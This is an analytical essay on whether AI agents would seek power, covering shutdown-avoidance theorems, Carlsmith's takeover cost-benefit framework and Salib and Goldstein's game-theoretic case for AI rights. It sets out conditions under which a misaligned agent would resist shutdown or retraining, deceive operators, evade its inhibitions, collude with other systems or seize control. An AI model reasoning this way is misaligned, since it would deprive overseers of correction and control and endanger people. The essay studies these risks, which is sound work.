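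Swapping rewards gives the same answer. If an order gives shutdown the top reward, exchanging that reward with any room's makes the agent prefer that room. Every order that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to three that favour staying on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove more generally that if there are n different swaps like this, at least n times as many orders favour the larger set of options. With 999 rooms, a patient agent would choose shutdown under only one in a thousand orders.

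How often the agent chooses shutdown depends heavily on its patience. If γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so if the corridor's reward is drawn in the same way as the others, it chooses shutdown half the time.

The agent in this example walks into a room and stays there, without taking over anything. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in their sense disempowers others. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorem covers only optimal agents that can observe everything in a finite environment, while real agents are rarely optimal and see only part of the world.

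In an earlier paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled resource gathering directly. Their agent divides its resources among separate regions of its environment, and each allocation affects what resources it has at the next step. This model is closer to the original worry, but any result about such an agent depends on the rules that govern its regions.

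### Four ways of having more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that assumes less about the agent's goals and surroundings. In his model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. It maximizes expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probability. The utilities it assigns to outcomes are random, subject to three conditions: every outcome is equally likely to get a high utility, no range of possible utilities has zero probability, and the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

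A plan for moving through the tree gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of these probability distributions. He defines "wider" in four ways, and random agents favour power under three of them.

Under the simplest definition of power, called inclusion, position A gives an agent more power than position B if the agent could do everything from A that it could do from B, and more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose A, because A can't be worse and might be better. Survival roughly fits this definition, since a surviving agent can usually produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. So does information the agent can get without giving anything up, since the agent can always ignore it.

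Interiority is more demanding. It requires A to extend the agent's range of options in every direction, so that whatever the agent wants, it can do at least slightly better from A. A random agent then chooses A with probability 1, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Money, energy and computing power come close to meeting this condition, though only with some idealization.

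Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit either definition, because nearly every option closes off something that another leaves open. His other two definitions therefore ignore which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. On permuted inclusion, A gives more power if its range contains a relabelled copy of B's range and something else besides. This sounds reasonable, but random agents need not favour it. Suppose an agent can go up, which gives it one plan, or down, which gives it a choice of two:

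| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, plan A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, plan B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down gives the agent more power because it offers plan A, which is a copy of going up with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, and also plan B. But the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2. These preferences are equally likely, so plan B doesn't make the agent more likely to go down. Permuted interiority requires the relabelled copy of one option to fit inside the range of the option that gives more power, with room to spare on every side. Random agents are then more likely than not to choose the option that gives more power, though they aren't certain to.

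Some pairs of options can't be ranked by any notion of power that random agents reliably favour. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than about 0.92. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers to make that outcome more likely, which gives it 0.25 rather than about 0.11. Which option a random agent probably prefers depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't work that out merely from not knowing the agent's goals.

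Whether an agent would seek power is less uncertain when it could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than that, whether its goals are easy or hard to satisfy. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The argument gives much less reason to expect power-seeking in a world where many agents hold each other in check and none has a realistic chance of dominating. Tarsney's results therefore fit the threshold reading of "necessarily" better than the universal one.

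Arguments that agents with most goals would seek power don't show that an agent would take power away from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. He thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer, but he leaves the exact conditions open.

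### What random desires do and don't favour

Gallow asks a similar question in *Instrumental Divergence* and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Sia may care about how she reaches a result as well as the result itself. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, for example, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations to turn humanity into computers.

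With desires this unconstrained, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts in a one-off decision, however one describes them. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer seizing a power station as leaving it alone. Gallow finds three biases in more complicated decisions, but none is clearly a drive for power.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to many different worlds averages out the good and the bad, so it is seldom the best option. An act with one certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, this raises the probability that Sia chooses one act to about 38 percent and lowers the probability of another to about 29 percent. It isn't obvious that seizing power leaves less to chance than living quietly, because people's response to an attempt on their survival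 might be very hard to predict.

Sia also tends to choose options that lead to further choices. If she can either take today's prize and end the game or wait for tomorrow's, she will probably wait, because her favorite prize probably comes later. The same mechanism kept the agent out of shutdown, but Gallow shows that it can also lead Sia to risk her survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, since most of the plans open to her begin with playing.

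The third bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose that if she changes them, she will later choose prize *a*, while if she keeps them, she can choose either *a* or *b*. She keeps her desires in two of these three possible outcomes, so if each is equally likely to be the one she prefers, she will keep them two times in three.

Gallow adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to name a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Tarsney answers this sort of point by arguing that the exact odds hardly matter for safety, since a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is already far too high. Tarsney is right about the stakes, but Gallow's results don't support a 50 percent chance of anything as specific as taking over the world, which is one of a great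 many possible acts.

A better reply is that Gallow makes Sia's desires too random. Knowing that she loves one world reveals nothing about how she feels about another that differs from it by a single grain of sand. Marklund and colleagues made a similar assumption about people's preferences, which made their information requirement look larger than it need be. Gallow's assumption makes power look less useful than it would be to most agents anyone is likely to build. For example, an agent that wants more digits of pi will want them in almost any circumstances, and more computers will almost always help it get them.

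This reply seems convincing, but accepting it means giving up a claim that made instrumental convergence attractive, that one can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing anything about its goals. Gallow concludes that researchers need to find out what desires AI systems will actually have.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow and Omohundro agree that agents will often protect their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires this. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. Once an agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't irrational for failing to take the means to it, just as someone who gives up wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational for ceasing to practise.

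The argument may be right about what counts as irrational, but it is less useful for predicting how a maximizer would behave. Suppose engineers tell an agent that tomorrow they will change its goal from making paperclips to making staples. If the agent ranks today's options by how many paperclips they will produce, it will rank allowing the change low. It still has the old goal when it chooses, so the timing problem doesn't arise. Another agent might follow its current goals without judging its future selves by them. Instrumental rationality doesn't rule that out, so whether a trained agent would defend its goals depends on how it makes decisions as well as on how capable it is.

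### How much power a goal calls for

Many goals don't call for much power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an action serves a goal only in comparison with some alternative. In his example, eating people would serve almost any goal a man named Brett might have better than eating poison would. That is a reason to fear Brett only if those are likely to be his only two options.

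Sharadin thinks that the usual argument about resources makes the same mistake. Having extreme amounts of resources rather than none helps with almost any goal, but agents will seldom face that choice. The argument for danger depends on extreme amounts helping more than moderate ones, which he thinks is false for a great many goals. If he wants a stick of gum, a dollar is as good as a million. Guaranteeing agents a basic income could even keep them from having to choose between extreme resources and none.

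Yudkowsky and Soares could answer in two ways. One is that a superintelligence would prefer plans that are more likely to work, and more resources can usually raise the odds a little. Even a simple plan could fail because the shop is shut or someone steals the dollar. This makes Sharadin's claim of exactly equal odds hard to defend, but a tiny gain in reliability is a weak motive for taking over the world, especially if the attempt could fail.

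Their other answer is better. They expect an AI system to have a huge number of goals, and only one has to be open-ended for the agent to have a use for unlimited resources. Suppose an agent has 100 goals and can fully satisfy 99 of them with modest resources. If the last is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, the agent can use everything left over for that. Sharadin's gum example shows that some goals are modest, but an agent would be safe only if all its goals were modest or some other goal outweighed the immodest ones.

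### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that agents might have goals that outweigh the pursuit of power. In his view, defenders of the argument for catastrophe often show only that power would be useful, then assume that agents would pursue it. The argument works, he adds, only if agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

He finds this gap in the work of Turner and colleagues. Their theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which matters most once an agent is already doing something that makes people want to shut it down. The theorem then helps explain why people couldn't simply switch the agent off, but not why it was dangerous to begin with. Seeking power in their sense also doesn't have to be sinister, since an agent that wanted to save the whales would want to be in a better position to do so.

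The inference that an agent will seek power because power would be useful to it is easier to defend for some agents than for others. Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank, but an agent that maximizes expected utility and has no goals that count against a profitable theft has no such restraint. Tarsney considers agents with a basic aversion to seeking power, and suggests that if we knew nothing about their goals, a basic attraction to seeking it would be equally likely, so the overall tendency might survive. But developers try to instil only the aversion, so Thorstad's objection has more force for real agents than it would if we knew nothing about their goals.

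The best argument for the step to catastrophe is that people are an obstacle to almost any ambitious plan they dislike. They can switch an agent off, change its goals or build a rival to it. An agent that wanted to be safe from all of this for a very long time would have a reason to disempower people permanently. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this process in detail, from hidden copies of the AI to factories that people can't shut down.

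Gallow doubts that the reasoning holds for arbitrary goals. People may be useful to an agent, and a world without other decision-makers might leave it with fewer choices. Thorstad adds that an agent could value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe for them. The defence works best for an agent with open-ended, long-term goals, no strong scruples and a good chance of near-absolute power. Such an agent seems quite possible, but the theorems don't show that it would be typical.

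### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that the theorem proves too much. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a closed network of states. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states but can never leave, and each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the reasoning used to show that agents would avoid shutdown also implies that they would enter Dreamland.

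In the small case, suppose that nine dream states replace shutdown and the three rooms stay as they were. The agent can now settle in any of 12 places, and if their rewards are all drawn in the same way, the best one is in Dreamland nine times in 12. A patient agent, which previously avoided shutdown three times in four, would now choose to be shut away in Dreamland three times in four.

Thorstad sees two possible responses. Defenders of the original argument might accept the result, but then the danger is easy to remove by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them about equally. He has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it undermines the original argument, because if dividing a state into many doesn't change an agent's behaviour, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

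Defenders should choose the second response and accept some of its drawbacks. An agent whose goals concern the outside world has no reason to distinguish one dream from another, so Dreamland is a single outcome for it, just as shutdown is, and adding more dreams doesn't make Dreamland more attractive. Tarsney's definition of power by inclusion leads to the same conclusion without counting any states. An agent that stays out of Dreamland can usually get the same result in the outside world as it would by entering, just by doing nothing, and it can do other things too.

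Defenders have to give up the numbers. The figure "three times in four" comes from a model with four equally promising end states, and someone who divided the same world differently would get a different figure. An agent that did care about its own dreams would be attracted to Dreamland, but it would have a reason to secure the computer that ran them before going in.

### Shuffled goals and trained goals

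Thorstad's most serious objection is that we learn little about the goals an agent will have by shuffling its goals. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values the results at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. The odds of avoiding shutdown in the small case are the same. Yet nobody would conclude that the person had a three in four chance of being a criminal, or that only luck kept them from being one. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making the person any more dangerous.

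Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that designers usually try to give an AI system a good reward function, which makes some shuffles more likely than others, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli connect the theorem with training. They call a decision procedure retargetable if, whenever it chooses the smaller set of outcomes, one can rearrange its settings so that it chooses the larger set instead. The procedure doesn't have to be optimal, so an agent that learns by trial and error can qualify. An agent that does the same thing whatever its settings does not.

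Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which rewards are few and far apart. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so rearranging the rewards can't send it anywhere else. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can learn to reach distant rooms, so changing the rewards can redirect it. They suggest that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a method that can produce agents for many tasks is more useful. They also speculate that different rewards would give a highly capable agent different internal goals, most of which would favour seeking power.

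This explains why agents might become more inclined to seek power as training improves. It doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because developers still don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Even if a method could produce a power-seeking agent under most settings, developers could repeatedly use it under the settings that don't produce one.

A stronger reply considers the goals developers have a reason to train, rather than random ones. One could easily reward an agent for staying in the starting room, but nobody would pay for it. People want agents that can run a business or find a cure, and such tasks need money, computing power, access to other systems and uninterrupted time. Training that rewards success at these tasks may favour agents that gather and guard such resources, even if no one rewards power for its own sake. Power would then be more useful for trained goals than for shuffled ones.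 Thorstad himself reports that defenders of the argument for catastrophe often say it is hard to find useful goals for which power has no value.

The reply makes it plausible that trained agents would find power useful, but it doesn't show that they would pursue it regardless of the consequences. Developers also reward honesty, restraint and respect for people's wishes, and a person can run a business well without wanting to control the world. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn such limits even from imperfect training. Using Russell's cancer example, he asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

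The answer shows that the model knew what people would object to, but an interview can't establish whether that knowledge would keep an agent from doing those things. An agent with good values and a deceptive one would both have refused. Thorstad himself makes this point in another context, observing that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly help itself by announcing the plan.

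## When taking control would pay for a misaligned agent

Power can be useful to an agent but not worth trying to take. Whether a misaligned agent would try to take control also depends on what it could gain by behaving well and what it would lose if it failed.

### Carlsmith's five factors

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) offers a way to make this comparison. The agent weighs its favourite plan for taking over against its best benign option, which is the best thing it could do, by its own values, without trying to take control. Five factors decide the choice:

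- B is how much the agent values its best benign option.
- T is how much it values the world it would control after a successful takeover, leaving aside how it got there.
- I is how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. Carlsmith calls these objections inhibitions.
- p is its chance of success.
- F is how much it values the situation in which it tries and fails.

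In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith applies the same scheme to an employee thinking of hacking her company's payment system to steal money. For her, B would be keeping her job, T would be life with the money, I would be her qualms about theft, and F would include prison.

Carlsmith doesn't combine the factors in a formula. The condition below is a simplification of his framework that treats them all as numbers on one scale. A takeover pays when:

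p(T − I) + (1 − p)F > B

Suppose that T is 100 and F is 0. The chance of success the agent needs then depends on the other two factors:

| Best benign option (B) | Inhibitions (I) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | More than 99% |
| 1 | 0 | More than 1% |
| 99 | 5 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, even a takeover certain to succeed would be worth only 95 to the agent, so it would do better to behave.

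The value of failure, F, matters too. If B is 50 and there are no inhibitions, the agent needs a 50 percent chance of success when F is 0, but a 75 percent chance when F is −100. If F is as high as B, any chance is enough. An agent that expects its owners to delete it tomorrow even if it obeys is in this position, since a failed rebellion would leave it no worse off.

The formula leaves some things out. An agent with an absolute rule against killing wouldn't deduct a few points for each death, and a real agent might not calculate expected values at all. T also has to describe a takeover that the agent could carry out. Carlsmith points out that someone might like to be given a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want it if they could only get it by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

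The comparison also arises only for agents that care about outcomes in the world, stick to their plans long enough to finish them, and consider a takeover as an option. Carlsmith imagines a sociopath who would happily rob an elderly neighbour but never thinks of it. He expects people to build agents that meet most of these requirements, because a good assistant or company manager would meet them too.

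### When success is almost certain

The classic argument tacitly assumes that takeover is easy, which means p is near 100 percent and I is near zero. F then stops mattering, and the agent does better by taking control whenever T is even slightly higher than B.

Carlsmith illustrates this with Bostrom's example of an AI system that has to make at least one paperclip. The system makes one but can't be sure that it succeeded, so it takes over the world to check and recheck. Suppose that behaving well leaves a one in 10,000 chance that there is no paperclip, and that controlling the world would reduce this to one in a million. If takeover has no downside and is certain to work, the system gains by it. But if a failed attempt would leave it without the paperclip, it gains only if the chance of failure is below about one in 10,000. Carlsmith notes that a 1 percent chance of failure would make the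 plan look unappealing.

An agent can want good things for people and still want to take control from them. Suppose an agent wants only to end disease and poverty, and believes that human governments will eventually achieve 99 percent of what it could achieve by itself. For this agent, B is 99 and T is 100, so it would gain from a safe and bloodless takeover. It would hold back only if it also objected to ruling people without their consent, which would either raise I or make the resulting world less attractive to it.

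Inhibitions may offer little protection against such a capable agent. An agent with a rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't consider lying, or it might build another system that lacks the rule. Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour, because blocking one plan leaves a similar one open. If the agent can succeed only by hacking data centres or deceiving its operators, there are fewer similar plans to block. Carlsmith thinks fairly imprecise training against such behaviour might then be enough.

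Even if a takeover is nearly certain to succeed, T may not be higher than B. Carlsmith describes someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and also wants to make a paperclip. Taking over the world to secure the paperclip would mean a month away from home, building infrastructure and hacking computers. Staying home is better for this person, even though it makes the paperclip slightly less certain. Defenders of the classic argument can reply that a sufficiently powerful agent could take over without giving up any time with its family, but that would require still more capability.

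### Goals that are modest, cautious or short-term

How much chance of success an agent needs depends heavily on what it would do with more resources. Suppose that its best benign option gives it a thousandth of the world's resources, a takeover would give it all of them, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. Three agents in this position would need very different odds:

| How value grows with resources | Value of the benign option, compared with owning everything | Chance of success needed |
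|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.1% | More than 0.1% |
| With the square root | 3.2% | More than 3.2% |
| Levels off early | 99% | More than 99% |

In the last row, a hundred-thousandth of the world's resources gives the agent half of all the value it could ever get. An example is the value function x/(x + 0.00001), where x is the agent's share of the resources. Such an agent is nearly satiable, because a modest share gives it almost everything it wants.

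These agents also differ in their attitude to risk. An agent whose value grows in proportion to resources is indifferent between a certain tenth of the world and a one in ten chance of all of it. The other two prefer the certain tenth. In expected utility theory, being averse to gambling with resources means that each additional unit of resources adds less value than the last. Some agents might be even more risk-averse because they give the worst outcomes extra weight, and they would need even better odds to gamble.

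A single open-ended goal gives an agent a use for unlimited resources, as Yudkowsky and Soares argued, but that goal may have little influence on what the agent does. If satisfying its modest goals is worth 99 points and calculating as many digits of pi as possible is worth at most one more, the agent won't risk the 99 to gain the one unless it is almost certain to succeed. If instead every further digit adds the same amount of value without limit, the possible gain could outweigh all the agent's modest goals together, and the agent might accept a very small chance of success.

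A satiable agent's modest goals make it easy to satisfy, but it also needs some assurance that it will keep what it has. If there is a 10 percent chance that people will delete it and leave its goals unmet, a benign option that would otherwise be worth 99 is worth only about 89. The chance of success it needs before trying to take control falls by the same amount.

A short time horizon can make a takeover less worthwhile. An agent that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month. Suppose another agent cares half as much about each year as about the year before, and a takeover would take three years. T then falls from 100 to 12.5. If the benign option is worth 10 and arrives immediately, the agent needs an 80 percent chance of success to justify a takeover, instead of 10 percent.

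Many useful tasks are short, but some are not, such as managing a pension or helping a company grow for five years. Carlsmith finds no strong commercial argument for agents that care about the indefinite future, and he considers this a weak point in the classic argument. He also warns that agents could come to care about the indefinite future by accident. For example, developers might train a system to avoid harm and get one that tries to minimize harm over the entire distant future.

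### What a human-run future is worth to the agent

For an agent with open-ended goals, B may depend mostly on what people would do with the future. If value is fragile, that future would be worth little even to a slightly misaligned agent. The agent would then be in the position where B is 1 and T is 100, so a 2 percent chance of success would be worth taking.

One commenter on Carlsmith's post guesses that an AI agent capable of takeover would usually put the value of its best benign option "very close to zero", because its values would hardly overlap with ours and people wouldn't manage to promise it a share of the future.

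That guess is too confident, since it relies on assumptions about both people and the agent. People might never optimize the world very hard for anything, or at least not within the period the agent cares about. The agent might also care about finishing its assigned work, or about how it behaves, and a human-run world could satisfy these desires. Even if people don't share its values, an agent that can own things could still get some of what it wants, as a paperclip maximizer could by buying steel.

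People can therefore make takeover less attractive without changing the agent's final goals. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an agent wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and the consequences of doing it. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that theft is wrong and by making it difficult. He thinks AI research has concentrated too much on extremes, such as an agent that could be trusted with any amount of power, or security that would hold however bad the agent's motives were.

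### A game between people and AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving misaligned AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. Corporations already have these rights, although they are not human and often pursue goals the public doesn't share. They intend the proposal for moderately powerful AI systems, which might defeat humanity in a conflict but could also lose.

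Salib and Goldstein begin with the law as it stands. An AI company owns its systems and may delete or retrain them at will. If a system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the owner has a good reason to replace it. The system has a reason to resist, and if it does, the police and eventually the army will take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

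| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking whether people attack it (1,000 instead of 0) or leave it alone (5,000 instead of 3,000). The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that both would like to avoid. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

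A right not to be deleted would give an AI system reason to obey people only under some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right would let people exploit the system but oblige them to treat it better, so that an obedient system got 1,500 and people got 3,500. The system would then obey, since fighting would bring it only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the system. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, so no such arrangement would be stable. The system would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, because people would get less whenever they treated it better.

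Trade can benefit both sides. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power that it could use as it liked. Without enforceable contracts, whichever side received its goods first could refuse to deliver its part. Salib and Goldstein assign each side 3 points per exchange when contracts are enforceable. A successful attack earns far more, 5,000 points, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and fight only once. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001 points, slightly more than it would from a successful attack.

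### Whether trade would keep the peace

War is still a danger in this game even when the two sides can trade. If each side expects the other to attack, attacking first is still the best response. Salib and Goldstein recognize this and call the new game a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they don't trust one another.

How much trust the AI needs depends on how much trade it expects. Suppose that people will either attack at once or trade for as long as they can. The AI should trade only if its confidence that people will trade is above these levels:

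| Exchanges expected | Total for each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |

A suspicious agent will therefore risk peaceful trade only if it is much more profitable than conquest. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, while people could still easily dominate them, because giving up that advantage would show that people meant to cooperate.

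Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds are needed. This is true only for very patient traders. If each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, short of the 5,000 that trade must exceed to be the better choice. Trade exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per round, or about 20 percent a year with one exchange a day. A small risk in each round that the relationship will end has the same effect, so an AI system that expects its owners to replace it within a year has little reason to value future trade.

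The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with the same total no matter when it attacks, so it loses everything it earned from earlier trade. In a three-round version in the paper's appendix, each exchange is worth 4 and a one-sided attack is worth 10. Three exchanges bring each side 12. If an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, it could trade twice, attack in the last round, and finish with 18. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation depends on neither side knowing which round will be the last. Even then, a trader that keeps its past earnings either way has to weigh an attack only against future trade.

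These objections don't defeat the proposal, but they show that it needs long relationships and large gains. Salib and Goldstein offer some evidence that trade between people promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Salib and Goldstein also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite.

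They also mention a case in which gains from trade did not protect a group. The Portuguese Inquisition persecuted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and kept their assets, while the whole kingdom bore the losses from damaged commerce. Gains from trade protect a group only if those who could rob it would themselves lose by doing so. A model with one player called "people" and another called "AI" can't represent this problem.

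### When people's work is worth less than their upkeep

Once people have sold their land and machines, they can keep trading only by selling their work. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still do so even if AI systems eventually do every job better. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone who is worse at a job can be worthwhile if the person hiring has a better use for their time. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant who takes a full hour charges $300, so she hires the accountant.

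An AI system could copy itself to do more work at once, but it might still run short of computer chips. A system whose goal is to find prime numbers might be better than people at everything, including maintaining its own computers. But each hour of chip time it spent controlling a repair robot would be an hour it couldn't spend finding primes. It might therefore trade with people for the repairs, perhaps offering medicines that it could design using little chip time. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily end this trade, since it would also make the system's chip time more valuable.

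The arrangement fails if people use up a resource the system is short of. People need energy to live, though not advanced chips. If energy is scarce and the system can do repairs with less of it than people use, hiring them wastes energy. Salib and Goldstein say the system would then have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

The same problem can arise even when trade is profitable. Suppose that a worker's labour is worth 10 units a day to an AI system, but the land and energy that keep the worker alive would yield the system 15. As long as the worker owns these resources and the law protects that ownership, both sides can gain from trade. But the system would gain 5 units a day by taking the resources and doing without the worker. Comparative advantage explains why people with secure property would find work, but it doesn't guarantee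 that their wages would cover the cost of living. Working horses could still do useful things after engines became cheap, but often not enough to pay for their feed. Nor does comparative advantage guarantee that the powerful would respect anyone's property.

War destroys resources, so both sides could gain from a settlement even where labour has no value. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of winning, it could expect 72 percent and people 8 percent. The two sides could still agree on peace, but people would keep only between 8 and 28 percent. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent,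 people could hope to keep only about 1 to 2 percent.

One way to make war less attractive to an AI is to reduce what it would gain by winning. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple advanced chip production after an AI attack, which would hurt AI systems far more than people. Even an unreliable off switch would help by making rebellion risky. Whether such measures would work against a very capable agent depends on how well people could contain it.

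Property rights could also make an AI system more dangerous, because it could spend its earnings on computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight, require them to report how they use computing power, and deny them any right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. They think rights would reduce the danger on balance, because without rights a conflict with a moderately powerful system is practically certain. But that certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. A system with modest goals or strong inhibitions might never attack even without rights, so the extra power that rights give it could increase the overall risk.

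### Deals and promises

People could also offer an AI system a share of future resources if it doesn't try to take over, or if it helps with safety research. How large a share it would take to persuade the system depends on its goals. Suppose an agent whose value grows in proportion to resources has a 10 percent chance of taking over everything, and would get nothing if it failed. It should accept any guaranteed share above 10 percent. The nearly satiable agent described earlier would do better with a guaranteed thousandth of the resources than with the same gamble.

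But neither agent can be certain that people will keep their promise. For the agent with open-ended goals, an offer of 15 percent beats a takeover attempt only if the agent is more than two-thirds sure of receiving its share. The satiable agent, offered a thousandth, needs to be only slightly more than 10 percent sure. Deals therefore look most promising with agents that want little, which also have the least reason to take over. They look least promising with an ambitious agent that has a good chance of success, because it would demand a large share and need to be very confident of receiving it.

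An ordinary contract can't provide that faith. Salib and Goldstein point out that no court could enforce an agreement not to destroy the other side, because after a breach there might be no court and nobody left to sue, so they rely on many small contracts instead. Large promises are even harder to believe when the two sides' relative strength is changing. If people expect AI systems to become much stronger, they may be tempted to attack while they can still win, and AI systems that foresee this may not want to wait. A system that expects to dominate later could also accept a generous deal now and break it when it no longer needs people's help.

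A deal for help with research has a further difficulty. The commenter who expects B to be near zero doubts that people could tell whether an AI system had done the work honestly. It might choose plans that looked harmless but improved its own position. People would then be rewarding a system they had reason to distrust, without being able to check its work.

Deals can still be useful despite these difficulties. If an offer raises B from 1 to 10, the chance of success an agent needs for taking control to be worthwhile rises from 1 percent to 10 percent. The offer will deter some agents whose chances fall between those figures, but not those already confident of winning.

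### Many AI systems instead of one

Another commenter on Carlsmith's post thinks the best-known stories of AI takeover, in which a single superintelligence faces an unprepared world, exaggerate the danger. The commenter expects there to be many AI systems with different goals, so any that tried to conquer the world would have to fight the others as well as people. It could usually do better by selling its services and buying what it wanted. The commenter adds that nearly everyone already lives among powerful strangers with different values, and that violent attempts to take over the world are much rarer than they would be if different values were enough to cause them.

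A balance of power can change several of the five factors. It lowers the chance that any one system will succeed, and it lowers T if the system needs allies, since they will want a share of what it gains. Suppose that ten AI systems with different, open-ended goals could seize the world together and divide it equally. T falls from 100 to 10 for each of them. If B is 5, each now needs a 50 percent chance of success instead of 5 percent. Satiable systems would lose little by sharing, but they would have had little to gain from the takeover anyway.

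Carlsmith likewise thinks that rivals and better computer security could hold back the first superintelligent agent, and that earlier AI systems might be monitoring it. In his view, people may well be able to prevent any one agent from gaining an overwhelming advantage.

But he is less hopeful about AI systems as a group. If people depend on some AI systems to restrain others, the systems might combine against humans. They could also stop taking instructions without any agreement, each for its own reasons. Salib and Goldstein add that copies of one system with identical goals might act as a single agent, so a large population of AI systems might contain few independent parties.

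The comparison with human society is also weaker than it looks. People with different values are roughly equal in ability, depend on one another's work and can't copy themselves. Someone who wanted to rule the world would need millions of others to cooperate. Peace among people shows that different values don't always lead to conquest, but not what happens when one group no longer needs the other.

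A lawful path to power isn't necessarily safe either. A third commenter imagines AI systems that persuade politicians to allow heat pollution, then build self-replicating factories on the sea floor until the oceans boil. The example is extreme, but the point is sound. An agent might find that its best benign option is to grow rich under laws written when only people owned things. People might then lose control even though the agent had no reason to seize it.

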